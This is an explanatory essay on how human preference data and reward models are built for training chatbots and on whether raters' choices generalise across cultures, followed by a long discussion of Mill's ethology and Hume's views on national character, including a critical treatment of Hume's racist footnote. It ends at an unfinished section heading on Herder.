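# Universal Human Nature and Cultural Variation in Human Preference Data

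## What preference data record and what is in dispute

Preference data record which of several options people chose, or how they rated them, and developers use them to train and evaluate AI systems. The options are usually pieces of text, such as a chatbot's replies to the same message. A person marks the best reply, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more like it. The method is attractive because nobody can write down in advance everything a good reply should do, but people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of how training methods combine conflicting judgments.

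The people whose choices make up preference data may differ from the users of the finished system in where they live, what language they speak and how they grew up. Whether choices made in Ohio can guide a chatbot used in Uttar Pradesh depends partly on how much of what people want is common to all humans and how much comes from the society they grew up in.

### How developers make preference data

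Each record begins with a prompt, the message the system must respond to. The developer then assembles a candidate set, the options shown to a rater in one comparison. These are usually replies written by one or more language models. A rater is a person whose choices or ratings enter the data. Raters may pick the best reply, rank all the replies, score each one or write a criticism. Developers often break the richer formats into pairs, so picking one reply out of four yields three records, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one.

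*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a preference dataset called Community Alignment, gives an invented example in which someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users would like a reply that affirms their beliefs ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"). Another would like a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time"). A simplified version, in which raters must choose between only these two replies, raises most of the difficulties with preference data. When the research team, based mostly at Meta, had a language model write prompts for the dataset, they told it to avoid mental and emotional health.

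Zhang and colleagues point out that if the language model almost never writes a spiritual reply, raters never face the choice, and the data contain no information about it however many raters take part. They compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. For Community Alignment, they therefore instructed a model to write several replies together that represent diverse values.

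What a choice records also depends on what raters think they are doing. The Community Alignment instructions told raters to rely only on their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Many other projects give raters a rubric. Choosing the secular reply expresses a personal preference in Community Alignment, but under a rubric it may be a judgment that the reply follows the developer's rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating either as ground truth, because raters work under time pressure and in a cultural context, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

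### From choices to scores

A reward model is a model fitted to preference data that scores outputs by how much raters would prefer them. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often build one by taking a trained language model, removing its final output layer and attaching a component that produces a single number. To connect the numbers with the choices they mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula, named after a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

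1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the spiritual reply has a score of 2 and the secular reply a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73. The model predicts that raters will choose the spiritual reply 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give 95.

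The developer has the choices and needs the scores, so training runs this calculation in reverse. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one, and training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. If the spiritual reply scores 1 point higher than the secular reply, each rater who chose the spiritual reply adds 0.31 to the total and each rater who chose the secular reply adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 raters chose the spiritual reply, the total is smallest when the difference is almost exactly 1.

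Only the difference between two replies' scores affects the predicted choice, so scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. Pairwise data therefore cannot show whether raters found both replies moving or both useless.

The formula also has no term for who the rater is, which matters more for the question of human nature. In one town, every rater might be torn and pick the spiritual reply 73% of the time. In another, 73% of raters might be devout and always pick it, while the other 27% never do. The formula would give the same difference in scores for both towns. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that raters share a human intuition, that they are interchangeable, and that their disagreements are noise around a common truth. This assumption has worked well for tasks on which raters largely agree. Where they do not, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning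 For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling their comparisons produces a score that depends on who was sampled and how their choices were combined, rather than a neutral "human preference". Researchers have thus built a claim about universal human nature into the procedure because it makes estimation easier, usually without arguing for it.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The strength of this training matters a lot. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, a score difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the spiritual reply over the secular one by about 2.7 at strength 1 and by about 20 at strength 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate majority preference among raters into something the chatbot does almost every time. The whole procedure is called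 reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is one form of value learning, which means inferring what people want or value from their choices, ratings or behaviour so that an AI system can act on it.

### Three questions that come apart

Suppose now that two populations judge the grief replies. (A population is the whole group about which someone wants to draw a conclusion, as distinct from the sample of people actually asked.) In one of them 80 raters in 100 choose the spiritual reply, and in the other only 30 do. Arguments about such a result tend to mix up three questions:

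- Do populations differ in what they prefer?
- What causes the agreement or the difference?
- Which preferences should an AI system learn?

Even if the samples were good and the populations really do differ, the cause of the difference is still unknown. Religious belief may be more common in one place than in the other. Or belief may be equally common, but people in one place expect religious comfort from a priest or a relative and find it grotesque coming from a machine. The translator may have made one version of the secular reply sound curt. Recruitment could also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues screened all their raters for some knowledge of English, and they caution that the choices may not represent populations in which nobody speaks it. These explanations lead to different predictions about a third population that nobody has surveyed, so a developer who knows only the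 80 and 30 figures knows little about where else to apply them.

Agreement between populations needs explaining as much as difference does. If both populations had come out at 80, a universalist might point to grief as the reason. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026), a paper on digital stand-ins for the dead, describes grief as a near-universal response to loss, but this does not imply that nearly everyone wants the same form of comfort. The two populations might agree because the same church educated both of them, or because the secular reply was badly written.

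A developer who knows the cause of the gap must still decide what to build. If upbringing explains the whole gap between 80 and 30, one developer might conclude that the chatbot should follow local preference, since upbringing has shaped what will console people. Another might object that the 20 in 100 people in the more devout population who chose the secular reply would then receive a religious one. A third might have the chatbot ask about the user's beliefs before offering either kind of comfort, and that policy could be right whether or not populations differ. Unanimous preferences would not settle the question either, since there would still be a case against flattery even if raters everywhere preferred replies that flattered them.

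Raters who only imagine a bereavement may also misjudge what bereaved people want. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran alongside the dataset, respondents judged replies to other people's prompts, and the team acknowledges that these respondents might have applied different criteria to their own requests.

### Preference, value, norm and taste

A preference, in these data, is an ordering of options, such as one reply over another. A value is something a person holds to be important and could offer as a reason, such as faithfulness to God or honesty about death. A norm is a standard that members of a group expect one another to keep, such as not bringing up religion with strangers. A taste is a liking that needs no defence, such as a fondness for short replies, and people who have it do not think others are mistaken for lacking it.

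Raters can make the same choice for different reasons. Those who choose a secular reply over one that invokes God may include an atheist who objects to the religious content, a believer who thinks a machine has no business invoking God, and someone who simply liked the shorter sentence. The dataset records all three choices identically. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats this as the basic defect of modelling values through preferences. It argues that preferences bundle values together with other signals, cannot represent shared norms, and do not distinguish an addict's craving from an authentic wish.

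Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the broader outlook "preferentist" and argue against treating human preferences as basic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) attributes three assumptions to this outlook. The one that bears directly on human nature is that preferences adequately represent human values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, collects reasons to doubt this. People may choose differently than they would if they were informed and rational, they may have adapted their wishes to narrow circumstances, and they often don't act as they say they would. Preferentists reply on practical grounds that choices, unlike values, can be collected by the hundred thousand, and that economists have long used preference satisfaction as a workable stand-in for welfare. Collecting reasons along with choices narrows the gap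 between preferences and values somewhat. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the Community Alignment comparisons, which at least makes it possible to distinguish a rater who chose a response because of their atheism from one who wanted a shorter response.

Norms are the hardest of the four to recover from individual choices. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants as spiritual company, includes a user whose mother died eleven days earlier. Her aunts want a large gathering on the fortieth day, and she asks for help in doing it "the full way". One assistant, Ansari, scored +1 for acknowledging her grief, gently explaining that ritual wailing is religiously prohibited and declining to help organise a gathering for it. The language model Gemma-4-31B helped to plan the event as a catharsis and scored −1. If a rater were asked which reply the user would prefer, they could reasonably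 reverse those scores. The user had not stated her faith, and her aunts evidently regard the gathering as proper, so the family's custom conflicts with the tradition's rule. Someone has to decide which of them counts, and a larger sample of choices would not settle the question.

### Country, culture and language

Preference datasets generally label raters by country, because country is easy to ask about. But culture, meaning the beliefs, norms and practices that people acquire from one another, follows borders only loosely. A Catholic in Brazil may want much the same words at a funeral as a Catholic in Italy, but different words from a neighbour on the same street. Language is distinct from both country and culture. In India, Zhang and colleagues surveyed half of their participants in Hindi and half in English, according to the participants' own preference. A difference between the two groups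 might come from schooling, region, class or the translation, and averaging them into a single figure for India would hide it. On everyday prompts, the team found that values varied widely within each of five countries but little between them.

### Three answers

A universalist holds that people everywhere want much the same things, so the choices of any competent group of raters can stand in for everyone else's. On the national-character view, peoples differ in lasting ways in what they feel and want, so preference data show the character of whichever people the developer sampled. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, held that character forms by the same laws everywhere, though the resulting characters differ.

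All three views are compatible with a result of 80 against 30. The universalist will look for a flaw in the translation or a difference in circumstances that masks a common wish for comfort, and the believer in national character will take the figures largely at face value. Their predictions differ more clearly for people who move. If national character is durable, children born to parents from the more devout population should still make choices near 80 when they grow up in the other one. On Mill's account, their choices should shift as the circumstances that formed them change.

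## Mill's ethology: universal laws and different characters

Mill's prediction about people who move comes from a theory of how character forms. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he proposed a new science to work out that theory and named it ethology, from the Greek *ethos*, character. The modern study of animal behaviour, also called ethology, is unrelated. He made the proposal in Book VI, on the methods of the "moral sciences", his term for the study of mind and society. Leary (1982), in *The Fate and Influence of John Stuart Mill's Proposed Science of Ethology*, ranks the *Logic* among the most important works of its time for the human sciences, and it went through eight editions in Mill's lifetime. But Mill never produced the science, and psychologists have since abandoned the theory of the mind he meant to build it on.

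### The argument

In chapter 5 of Book VI, Mill reasons roughly as follows:

1. The same general laws govern every human mind. (Mill leaves open whether these laws are few or many.)
2. Under these laws, everything that happens to people alters their mental states and capacities to some degree, for a time or permanently.
3. What happens to people differs between any two individuals, and between any two nations or generations.
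4. So people come to differ in character, and a statement about how human beings feel or act can be only approximately true if it leaves out the causes.
5. The causes work in the same way everywhere, so exact laws can still describe how a given character comes about.

Mill concludes that mankind has no single character, but that "there exist universal laws of the Formation of Character".

On this view, irregular behaviour is not evidence against universal laws. Mill drew a comparison with astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, but no planet follows an exact ellipse because the planets pull on one another. The same laws of motion and gravitation produce both the rough pattern and the departures from it. Far more influences act on a mind than on a planet, so Mill expected the patterns in human behaviour to be even rougher.

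Step 2 is weaker than it looks because Mill claims that every event leaves some mark on a person without saying how large a mark. If upbringing hardly affects some preference, populations might agree on it to within a percentage point or two, and a universalist would be right for most practical purposes. Mill grants "a certain general resemblance" among people, and David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, had thought the resemblance very close. Mill's argument is a reason not to assume that populations agree, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much they do.

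### Empirical laws and causal laws

Mill uses "empirical law" for a regularity that holds wherever anyone has checked, but whose cause is unknown. A causal law states what a cause tends to produce when nothing counteracts it. An empirical law can fail outside the range of observation in two ways. First, the things that go together may both be effects of something else. Perhaps older raters choose the spiritual reply to the grief message more often than younger ones because schools taught prayer when they were children. In that case, ageing itself does not make people more devout, and the pattern will disappear within a generation or two. Second, one thing may cause the other, but only under conditions that are absent elsewhere. For example, bereavement may turn people towards religious comfort only if they grew up with a religion.

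Mill discusses the Psalmist's claim that all men are liars. He accepts that experience in some ages and countries supports it, but denies that lying is a law of human nature. He argues that lying becomes nearly universal where nearly everyone lives in circumstances that produce habitual distrust and fear. An observer who had never left such a country would see nearly everyone lie, and would be wrong to attribute this to human nature. Similarly, when every population sampled so far makes the same choice, the cause may be circumstances they share rather than human nature.

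Mill explains the caution of the old in the same way, attributing it to experience rather than to age itself. Over a long life, most old people have been hurt by taking risks, or have seen others hurt, and have come to associate risk with harm. Young people have had less of this experience and feel stronger urges towards adventure. Someone who knows these causes can predict exceptions that could not be predicted just from knowing that the old tend to be cautious. An old man who has met no more danger than most young men will be as incautious as they are, and a youth without strong inclinations will be as unenterprising as an old man.

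Mill says that maxims Englishmen have drawn from observing one another work well enough in England but are "apt to be very much at fault" when applied to Frenchmen, or to Englishmen of another century. Before relying on such a maxim abroad, one must find the causes that make it true at home and establish that they are also present there.

Mill still valued statistics. In chapter 9 he observes that theory can show which causes can produce an effect, but often not how common those causes are. He cites a bankruptcy official's report that misconduct had caused far more failures than misfortune had, which nobody could have deduced from first principles. He adds that such figures are a guide to new cases only as long as the remoter causes behind them stay the same. If 80% of raters in one population choose the spiritual reply, that is valuable information about that population, and on Mill's view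 it is an empirical law.

### From psychology to national character

For Mill, the study of character begins with psychology, which discovers the elementary laws of mind by observation and experiment. Ethology then deduces from those laws what kind of character a given set of circumstances tends to produce. Political ethology does the same for the character of a whole people or age.

Mill had associationist psychology in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, this theory holds that ideas become linked when they resemble one another or are often experienced together, until thinking of one brings up the other. Mill's father, James Mill, had already written a textbook on the theory, and Mill saw no need to write another.

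The caution of old people shows how the parts were meant to fit together. The psychological law is that painful experiences link the idea of an act with the idea of harm, and the relevant circumstance is that a long life usually contains many such experiences. It follows that long exposure to danger tends to make people cautious. The investigator then compares this causal law with the maxim, drawn from common observation, that old people are cautious, and looks for cases where their predictions differ, such as old people who have led sheltered lives.

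Mill insists that the laws of ethology state tendencies. Bodily strength tends to make people courageous, and having an interest in a question tends to bias their judgment of it. These statements remain true when something else prevents the effect, as when a strong man has been brought up to be timid. They may seem impossible to refute, because whenever the expected effect fails to appear, a defender can say that some unknown cause counteracted it. To guard against this, Mill requires deduction and observation to agree, since he trusts neither alone. He adds in chapter 9 that before supporters use a theory to predict a society's future, they must show that it would have enabled them to predict that society's present and past.

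Mill disagreed with the English philosopher Francis Bacon about the order of discovery. Bacon had taught that investigators should move from particular observations to middle principles and only then to the most general laws. Mill agreed that middle principles are the most useful part of a science, and he meant ethology to consist of them, but he thought that mature sciences usually find the general laws first and deduce the middle principles from them. He did see one good reason to gather empirical laws early. Newton could check his theory of gravitation against Kepler's laws, which summarised a mass of observations. If Newton had needed to deduce every recorded position of every planet instead, Mill says, the theory would probably have remained a hypothesis. Mill wanted ethology to be checked against common maxims about human nature in the same way.

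Mill considered political ethology the most important part of his scheme, but it was also the least developed. A people's opinions, feelings and habits result largely from the society that came before, and they shape the laws and customs of the society that follows. Mill complained that people paid less attention to the effect of institutions on character than to almost any other effect institutions have.

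### Why experiment could not found the science

Mill thought it hopeless to look for the laws of character more directly, by bringing children up in different ways and seeing how they turn out, even for someone with unlimited power over the children. The experimenter would need a record of every sensation and impression each child received, from long before it could speak, along with the child's own notions of where they came from. A single unrecorded event that seemed trivial might start a train of associations and spoil the result. Observing people in ordinary life is worse, since the observer controls nothing and even a person's close friends disagree about their character.

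Experimenters do not need the complete life histories Mill asked for. If researchers randomly assign a large number of children to two kinds of schooling, the unrecorded events of the children's lives will tend to balance out between the groups, so a difference in average outcome is evidence about the schooling. Statisticians developed this technique after Mill's death. It does not help with comparing nations, however, because researchers cannot randomly assign children's nationalities.

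Mill would have wanted to test claims about national character with his Method of Difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. If an effect appears in only one of them, that difference is the cause, or part of it. France and England differed in religion, law, landholding, diet and much else, so any of these might explain a difference in feeling. In a footnote, *Favourable cases for approximate generalizations*, Mill says that a complete experiment would require putting Englishmen into the circumstances of Frenchmen and observing how they felt and acted. He thought that people could not carry out such an experiment, "nor even approximate to" it. Migration and adoption do approximate to it, though imperfectly, since migrants often differ from those who stay, and families take many of their circumstances with them.

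In the same footnote, Mill considers a short cut: judging a nation by what it does collectively, through its popular sayings, the writers it admires and the laws it supports. He thinks these are the best evidence available but still leave a large margin of doubt, because they result partly from outside causes that would have affected any people in the same way. For example, a country that has just been invaded will sing martial songs whether or not its people are unusually warlike.

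### A hundred Frenchmen and a hundred Englishmen

That leaves comparison between large groups, which Mill says can be made in two ways. The first is to count how many people in each group show a certain mental tendency. Among equal numbers of Frenchmen and Englishmen, taken indiscriminately, more of the French may show it. The figures of 80 and 30 for the spiritual reply are counts of this kind. The second is to select a hundred men fairly from each nation, rank each hundred by how much of some characteristic they have, and compare the two men at each rank. If the Frenchman has more of it at every rank, the French as a group have more of it. Mill stresses that this is a comparison of degrees and proportions, so it does not sort the two peoples into different kinds.

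Even with such a result, a man's nationality may be almost useless for guessing his score. Suppose the Englishmen score 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, and the Frenchmen score 103, 102, 101 and so on down to 4. The Frenchman is ahead at all hundred ranks. But if we pick one man at random from each group, the Frenchman will have the higher score only about 52 times in 100, and the Englishman about 47 times.

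Mill doubted that anyone could know enough people well enough to make these comparisons, particularly where the differences are slight and more cases are needed to rule out chance. Surveys have largely removed that obstacle. Two random samples of 100 raters from the same population would almost never split 80 and 30 by chance. But Mill also required the cases to vary enough to rule out any circumstance that many of them shared, and a larger sample doesn't guarantee that. For instance, recruiting more raters for Community Alignment would not rule out the effect of knowing English as long as all of them had to know some.

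Perfect sampling would not have satisfied Mill either, because the result would still be an empirical law. The French had, or were thought to have, a settled national character. They then drove out their royal family and aristocracy, changed their institutions and lived through most of a century of upheaval. By the end, Mill says, their character had changed in important ways. No one could have predicted this from an accurate survey taken before the Revolution unless the survey had also identified what French character depended on.

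### Inborn differences as a remainder

Mill thought that investigators who find a difference between two peoples should first explain as much of it as they can by circumstances and the laws of mind. They should attribute only the remainder, "when there proves to be any", to congenital predispositions. He did not deny inborn differences, but he was unsure how large they were between individuals and thought them of secondary importance when comparing averages.

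Mill used this kind of reasoning in an October 1843 letter to Auguste Comte, the French founder of positivism. Comte had argued that women must be inferior by nature, because the lower classes had gradually emancipated themselves and women had not. Mill replied by distinguishing serfs from household slaves. Serfs worked their own small plots, supported families and made some of their own decisions, which taught them the foresight and self-reliance they later needed to win their freedom. Household slaves learned only to obey, and did not free themselves. Mill thought women's lives were more like those of household slaves, so one would expect the history Comte described even if women and men were born with the same capacities.

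The reply works because it makes Comte's explanation unnecessary. As a general procedure, though, the rule is biased toward surroundings. A child of musicians may inherit a good ear and also grow up among instruments. Anyone who follows Mill will attribute as much of the child's ability to the instruments as they can explain, and only the rest to heredity. Someone who started with heredity could reach the opposite result from the same facts. Subtracting one influence to find the other also assumes that the two add up, but an inborn disposition may show itself only in certain surroundings.

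Mill gives more careful advice in chapter 9, where he says that when a theory fails to account for something in a society, investigators should look for a circumstance they have overlooked or improve the theory. An unexplained difference between populations may therefore reflect investigators' ignorance rather than biology, especially while psychology is incomplete. The rule is best understood as placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a people is devout, idle or quarrelsome by nature.

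### The economists' mistake

Mill thought English political economists had mistaken local habits for human nature. He said they assumed, without noticing it, an intensity of competition that existed as a general fact of commerce only in Great Britain and the United States. They had seldom learned that a shopkeeper might care more about his ease or vanity than about his profit. Anyone who knew the habits of continental Europe, Mill added, knew how small a motive could outweigh the desire for money, even in business.

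Mill also accused the economists of mistaking English institutions for permanent ones. They discussed how a country divides its produce as though every society consisted of labourers, capitalists and landlords, all free to set their own price. This was true of England and Scotland but almost nowhere else. In slave countries the landlords owned the labourers. In India the state was almost the only landlord, and in France the farm labourer often owned both the land and the capital. Mill thought this error was easy to correct, because an economist could replace the false premises with true ones and repeat the reasoning, much as someone who has solved several algebraic equations can solve others of the same kind.

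An error about motives is harder to correct than one about who owns the fields in Ireland, which land records may settle, because no register lists how much an Irish shopkeeper cares about money. The economist has to find out what people want and why, which was the task Mill had given to political ethology. He thought that as ethology advanced, there would probably be fewer propositions that anyone could safely treat as universal principles of human nature.

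Mill did not object to simplification in itself. Economists reasoned as if people pursued only wealth, held back by dislike of work and love of present luxuries, though Mill remarked that no economist had ever been so absurd as to believe this. The assumption was reasonable where wealth was the main aim, provided that someone later allowed for other motives. The standard reward model makes the same type of simplification when it treats raters as interchangeable, and this can be defended in the same way if someone corrects for it afterwards. But Mill also held that in some subjects, such as government, national character enters at every step, so a correction at the end comes too late. This is probably truer of consoling the bereaved than of the corn trade.

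Mill's evidence about shopkeepers was poor by his own standards. He had not ranked, or even counted, a hundred of them from each country. He had spent a year in France as a boy, and Millgram (2008), in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, suggests that Mill's impressions of how the French and English differed were his model for the whole subject, which Millgram calls a "startlingly misguided" science of ethnic jokes. Mill's criticism of the economists still holds, because one well-described country with leisurely shopkeepers is enough to show that fierce competition isn't universal. The claim that only two countries had it would need much better evidence, as would the judgments of national character that Mill used to defend colonial rule over peoples he thought unready for democracy.

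### Why nobody wrote ethology

In 1843 Mill described ethology as "still to be created" but at last practicable. He believed psychologists already understood the general laws of mind well enough for a competent thinker to deduce, with near certainty, what character any set of circumstances would produce in people generally. Sixteen years later he told the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, in a letter that Millgram quotes, that he had long wished to take the subject up but had "never yet felt myself sufficiently prepared".

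Millgram suspects that Mill quietly dropped his science of character because he came to see that no science could do what he wanted. Mill may have been too busy or too tired, but Millgram finds this hard to believe of a man whose collected works fill thirty-three volumes and who had done so much preparatory work. Mill hoped to show that liberty makes a society happier, partly because free societies contain more original people. A science of character makes generalisations about types, but original people differ from the existing types, and from one another, in ways that nobody can foresee. There is therefore nothing general to say about what they are like or how they will affect everyone else's happiness.

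This guess is ingenious, but the dates do not support it. Mill published *On Liberty*, with its praise of originality, in 1859, the same year he told Bain that he was still not prepared to begin. The difficulty also affects only one use of the science. It does not affect questions about common traits, such as why English shopkeepers compete harder than French ones or why most raters in one population prefer a spiritual reply. Ethologists might even discover which circumstances produce more eccentrics without being able to describe the eccentrics in advance. Millgram could answer that this would still not show that eccentrics make a society happier, and he seems to be right about that.

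Mill's psychology may have had a more basic problem, which one of Millgram's illustrations shows. An infant comes to like its mother because she feeds it. She wears straw hats, so the child comes to like them too. Later the child sees advertisements in which people in straw hats drink a certain brand of cola, and it comes to like the cola. Millgram tells the story to show how far a person's tastes depend on accidents. If any chance pairing can create a taste, the laws of association can explain nearly every character after the event but predict hardly any beforehand. Mill could fairly reply that he was concerned with averages, and that whole nations share schools and laws even though mothers' hats vary. But he still had to deduce what a particular kind of school or law would do, and associationism gave him little basis for doing so, which would explain why he never felt prepared.

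Mill never gave up associationism, so its later collapse cannot explain why he failed to write the book, but it probably helps explain why nobody finished the work for him. Bain tried in *On the Study of Character*, but according to *De la science de l'esprit à l'étude du caractère*, a French article on Bain's psychology, he largely failed. He relied on phrenology, which explained character by the size of supposed organs in the brain, and gave biology so much weight that he ended up far from the science he had meant to complete.

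Some scholars think the project continued in another form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reading on which Mill began the research in later books, examining his own character in the *Autobiography*, women's character in *The Subjection of Women* and the character of democratic societies in *On Liberty*. Salvat (2021) argues in *Stillborn Yet Not Without Influence* that Mill's reasons for and against free competition reveal a moral agenda in the treatise on political economy he published instead of an ethology. Millgram also connects the two projects, suggesting that Mill wrote on economics partly to prove that a science could succeed without controlled experiments. Mill certainly continued to explain character by circumstances, but these books lack the systematic deduction from laws of mind that was supposed to distinguish ethology from ordinary shrewdness about people.

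### What survives without associationism

The deductive part of Mill's programme failed. He was wrong to think in 1843 that its premises were complete. Nobody can now derive the character of a people from the laws of association, and a developer cannot use a general theory of the mind to calculate how raters in an unsurveyed country will choose.

Neither the distinction between empirical and causal laws nor the statistical comparison of ranked groups depends on a particular theory of psychology. The distinction applies to any regularity whose causes are unknown, whether in medicine, farming or preference data. Mill's premise that everything modifies the mind was stronger than he needed. If upbringing strongly affects even some preferences, nobody can assume without evidence that one population's choices will hold for another.

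It is less clear what remains of the claim that the laws themselves are universal. Associationism gave the claim a definite meaning by naming the laws and applying them to every mind. Without named laws, a defender can attribute any persistent difference between populations to some unrecorded circumstance, so no observation can count against the claim. To test it, someone has to propose a law and specify which circumstances matter.

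Suppose the proposed law is that people come to prefer the kind of comfort they received as children. Children from the more devout population who grew up in the less devout one might then still choose the spiritual reply about 80 times in 100, provided that their own devout parents had raised them. Migration alone would therefore not distinguish Mill's account from a belief in fixed national character, because the parents would still have comforted their children in the same way. If secular families in the new country had instead adopted the children at birth, Mill's account with this law added would predict a figure near 30, while a believer in inborn national character would still expect one near 80.

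## Accounts of national character and attempts to measure it

Mill wanted ethology to explain national character, yet he barely defined the term. Varouxakis (1995), in *John Stuart Mill on French Thought, Politics, and National Character*, says Mill came closest to a definition in the *Logic*, with the phrase "the opinions, feelings, and habits of the people". That phrase would include the habit of eating every day, which isn't particular to any nation. A nation's character consists instead of the opinions, feelings and habits that are more frequent or stronger there than in other nations.

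Someone who calls the Swiss honest may mean any of four things:

- On average, the Swiss are more honest than other peoples.
- Most Swiss people are honest.
- The Swiss will still be more honest than others several generations from now.
- The Swiss are born more honest, and would be so wherever they grew up.

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. Suppose 30 in 100 raters in one population choose the spiritual reply to the grief message, and 10 in 100 in another. The averages differ, although most people in both populations choose the secular reply. If a survey forty years later finds 11 and 10, the difference was real but did not last. A difference can also last for centuries without being inborn, if each generation raises the next in the same way.

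### Hume on the uniformity of mankind

David Hume argued for the uniformity of mankind and for differences of national character in two works published in 1748. *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* holds that actions follow from motives as regularly as physical events follow from their causes. Hume attributes everything people have ever done to ambition, avarice, vanity, friendship and a few other passions, mixed in various degrees. He therefore advises anyone curious about the feelings and lives of the Greeks and Romans to study the French and English, because he thinks most of what is true of the modern peoples will also be true of the ancient ones.

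Hume imagines a traveller who describes a people without avarice, ambition or revenge, whose only pleasures are friendship, generosity and public spirit. Hume says we would call him a liar as surely as if he had reported seeing centaurs. Disbelief is reasonable when the report denies a motive as basic as revenge, but as a general rule it would let people reject any evidence against their beliefs about human nature. Someone who had lived only among devout people could dismiss a true report of a country where hardly anybody prays.

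Hume did not expect everyone in the same circumstances to act alike. He said that differences in manners between countries show how strongly custom and education mould the mind from infancy. This is close to Mill's view, since both men treated motives as universal but the resulting characters as varied. They disagreed about how safely an observer can apply conclusions about one people to another, though neither counted how often such conclusions failed. Mill thought that English maxims about human nature often failed when applied to the French, whereas Hume thought that French and English behaviour would seldom mislead anyone about the Romans.

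### Moral causes and climate

In "Of National Characters", from *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, Hume complains that ordinary people, once they have decided that a nation is cowardly or ignorant, admit no exceptions. Sensible people, he says, claim only that some qualities are more frequent in one nation than in its neighbours. They expect more wit from a Frenchman than from a Spaniard, while remembering that Cervantes was Spanish. Hume adds that a prudent man will trust a common Swiss more than a common Irishman because of nationality alone. The right amount of extra trust depends on how large the difference between the two nations is, and Hume had no way to measure it.

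Hume attributes such differences almost entirely to "moral causes", by which he means circumstances that work on the mind as motives or reasons, such as the form of government, wealth or poverty, and relations with neighbouring states. He gives little weight to "physical causes", meaning air and climate, which supposedly alter the temper by altering the body. He argues that people who often talk together pick up one another's feelings and manners, as if by contagion. If a new society happens to contain more industrious people than idle ones, or if its first rulers are passionate about liberty, that industry or love of liberty spreads. Children then absorb it more deeply than their parents did, because the mind is most impressionable in infancy.

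The best-known defender of the climate explanation was the French philosopher Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, also published in 1748, he argued that cold air tightens the fibres of the body and makes people vigorous and brave, while heat slackens them and makes people timid and sensitive to pleasure. He froze part of a sheep's tongue and saw the small projections on its surface shrink, which he took as evidence that cold dulls sensation. Montesquieu thought people could still influence character, and he wanted legislators to counteract the vices of their climate. He also did not think character was inborn, since he claimed that the children of Europeans born in India lost the courage he associated with Europe's climate.

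Hume's evidence about migrants, by contrast, counts against climate as the cause of national character. Spanish, English, French and Dutch colonists, he says, remain distinguishable from one another even in the tropics. He also observes that manners change abruptly at the Pyrenees, where one government ends and another begins, and he finds it inconceivable that the air should change at exactly the same line. Athens and Thebes were a short day's journey apart but had opposite reputations, while the Chinese, on his account, had a uniform character across a vast range of climates. Hume also says that the industry of the ancient Greeks had nothing in common with the indolence of the modern ones, though the climate of Greece presumably had not changed. This claim fits poorly with his advice to learn about ancient peoples from living ones.

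This is a good way to argue against climate, since Hume looks for cases where climate and government don't vary together and asks which of them character follows. His evidence is much weaker. He relied on reputation, not observation, for Theban dullness and Chinese uniformity, and the Thebans' reputation came largely from the Athenians. A foreigner may also see uniformity where there is none. Hume knew this, for he remarks that Europeans all look alike to eastern nations, much as strangers don't notice differences between provincial accents.

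Hume calls Jews in Europe notorious for fraud and modern Greeks deceitful and cowardly. As Qu observes in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry* (2025), he cannot blame governments for these supposed faults. The Jews he describes lived under many governments, and the Greeks lived in the same country as the Turks, whom he praises. The remaining explanation is their culture, but Hume gives no reason to think that Jewish or Greek culture promotes dishonesty. Qu calls this prejudice cultural bigotry, to distinguish it from the claim that a people is inferior by birth.

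### Hume's racist footnote

In 1753 Hume added a footnote to the essay saying he suspected all other races of being naturally inferior to whites. For the 1777 edition he narrowed the claim to Black people, and changed his statement that no non-white people had ever been civilised to say that scarcely any Black nation had been. He argued that a difference so constant across so many countries and ages must come from nature. He also wrote that poor and uneducated white people sometimes distinguished themselves, while enslaved Black people in Europe never did.

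The argument fails by the standards of the essay it accompanies. In that essay, Hume says that poverty and hard labour make common people unfit for science, and that oppressive government drives out the liberal arts. Slavery combines these conditions in an extreme form. Comparing enslaved people with free labourers therefore cannot isolate the effect of race, and observing slaves in several countries does not help, because they are all enslaved. Qu adds that Hume normally values theories that explain many effects by few causes, yet here he introduces a second kind of cause without asking whether the first would be enough.

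Hume also allowed no exceptions. He had heard of a learned Black man in Jamaica, probably the poet Francis Williams, and dismissed him as admired for slight accomplishments, "like a parrot, who speaks a few words plainly". Hume had criticized common people for condemning every member of a nation alike, but he condemned a whole race in the same way.

None of Hume's evidence against climate bears on whether national differences are inborn, since his "physical causes" include only air and climate. Colonists who keep their manners in the tropics might do so because their parents taught them or because they inherited a temperament. To distinguish these explanations, Hume would have needed to study children born to one people and raised by another.

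### Herder and the standard of comparison

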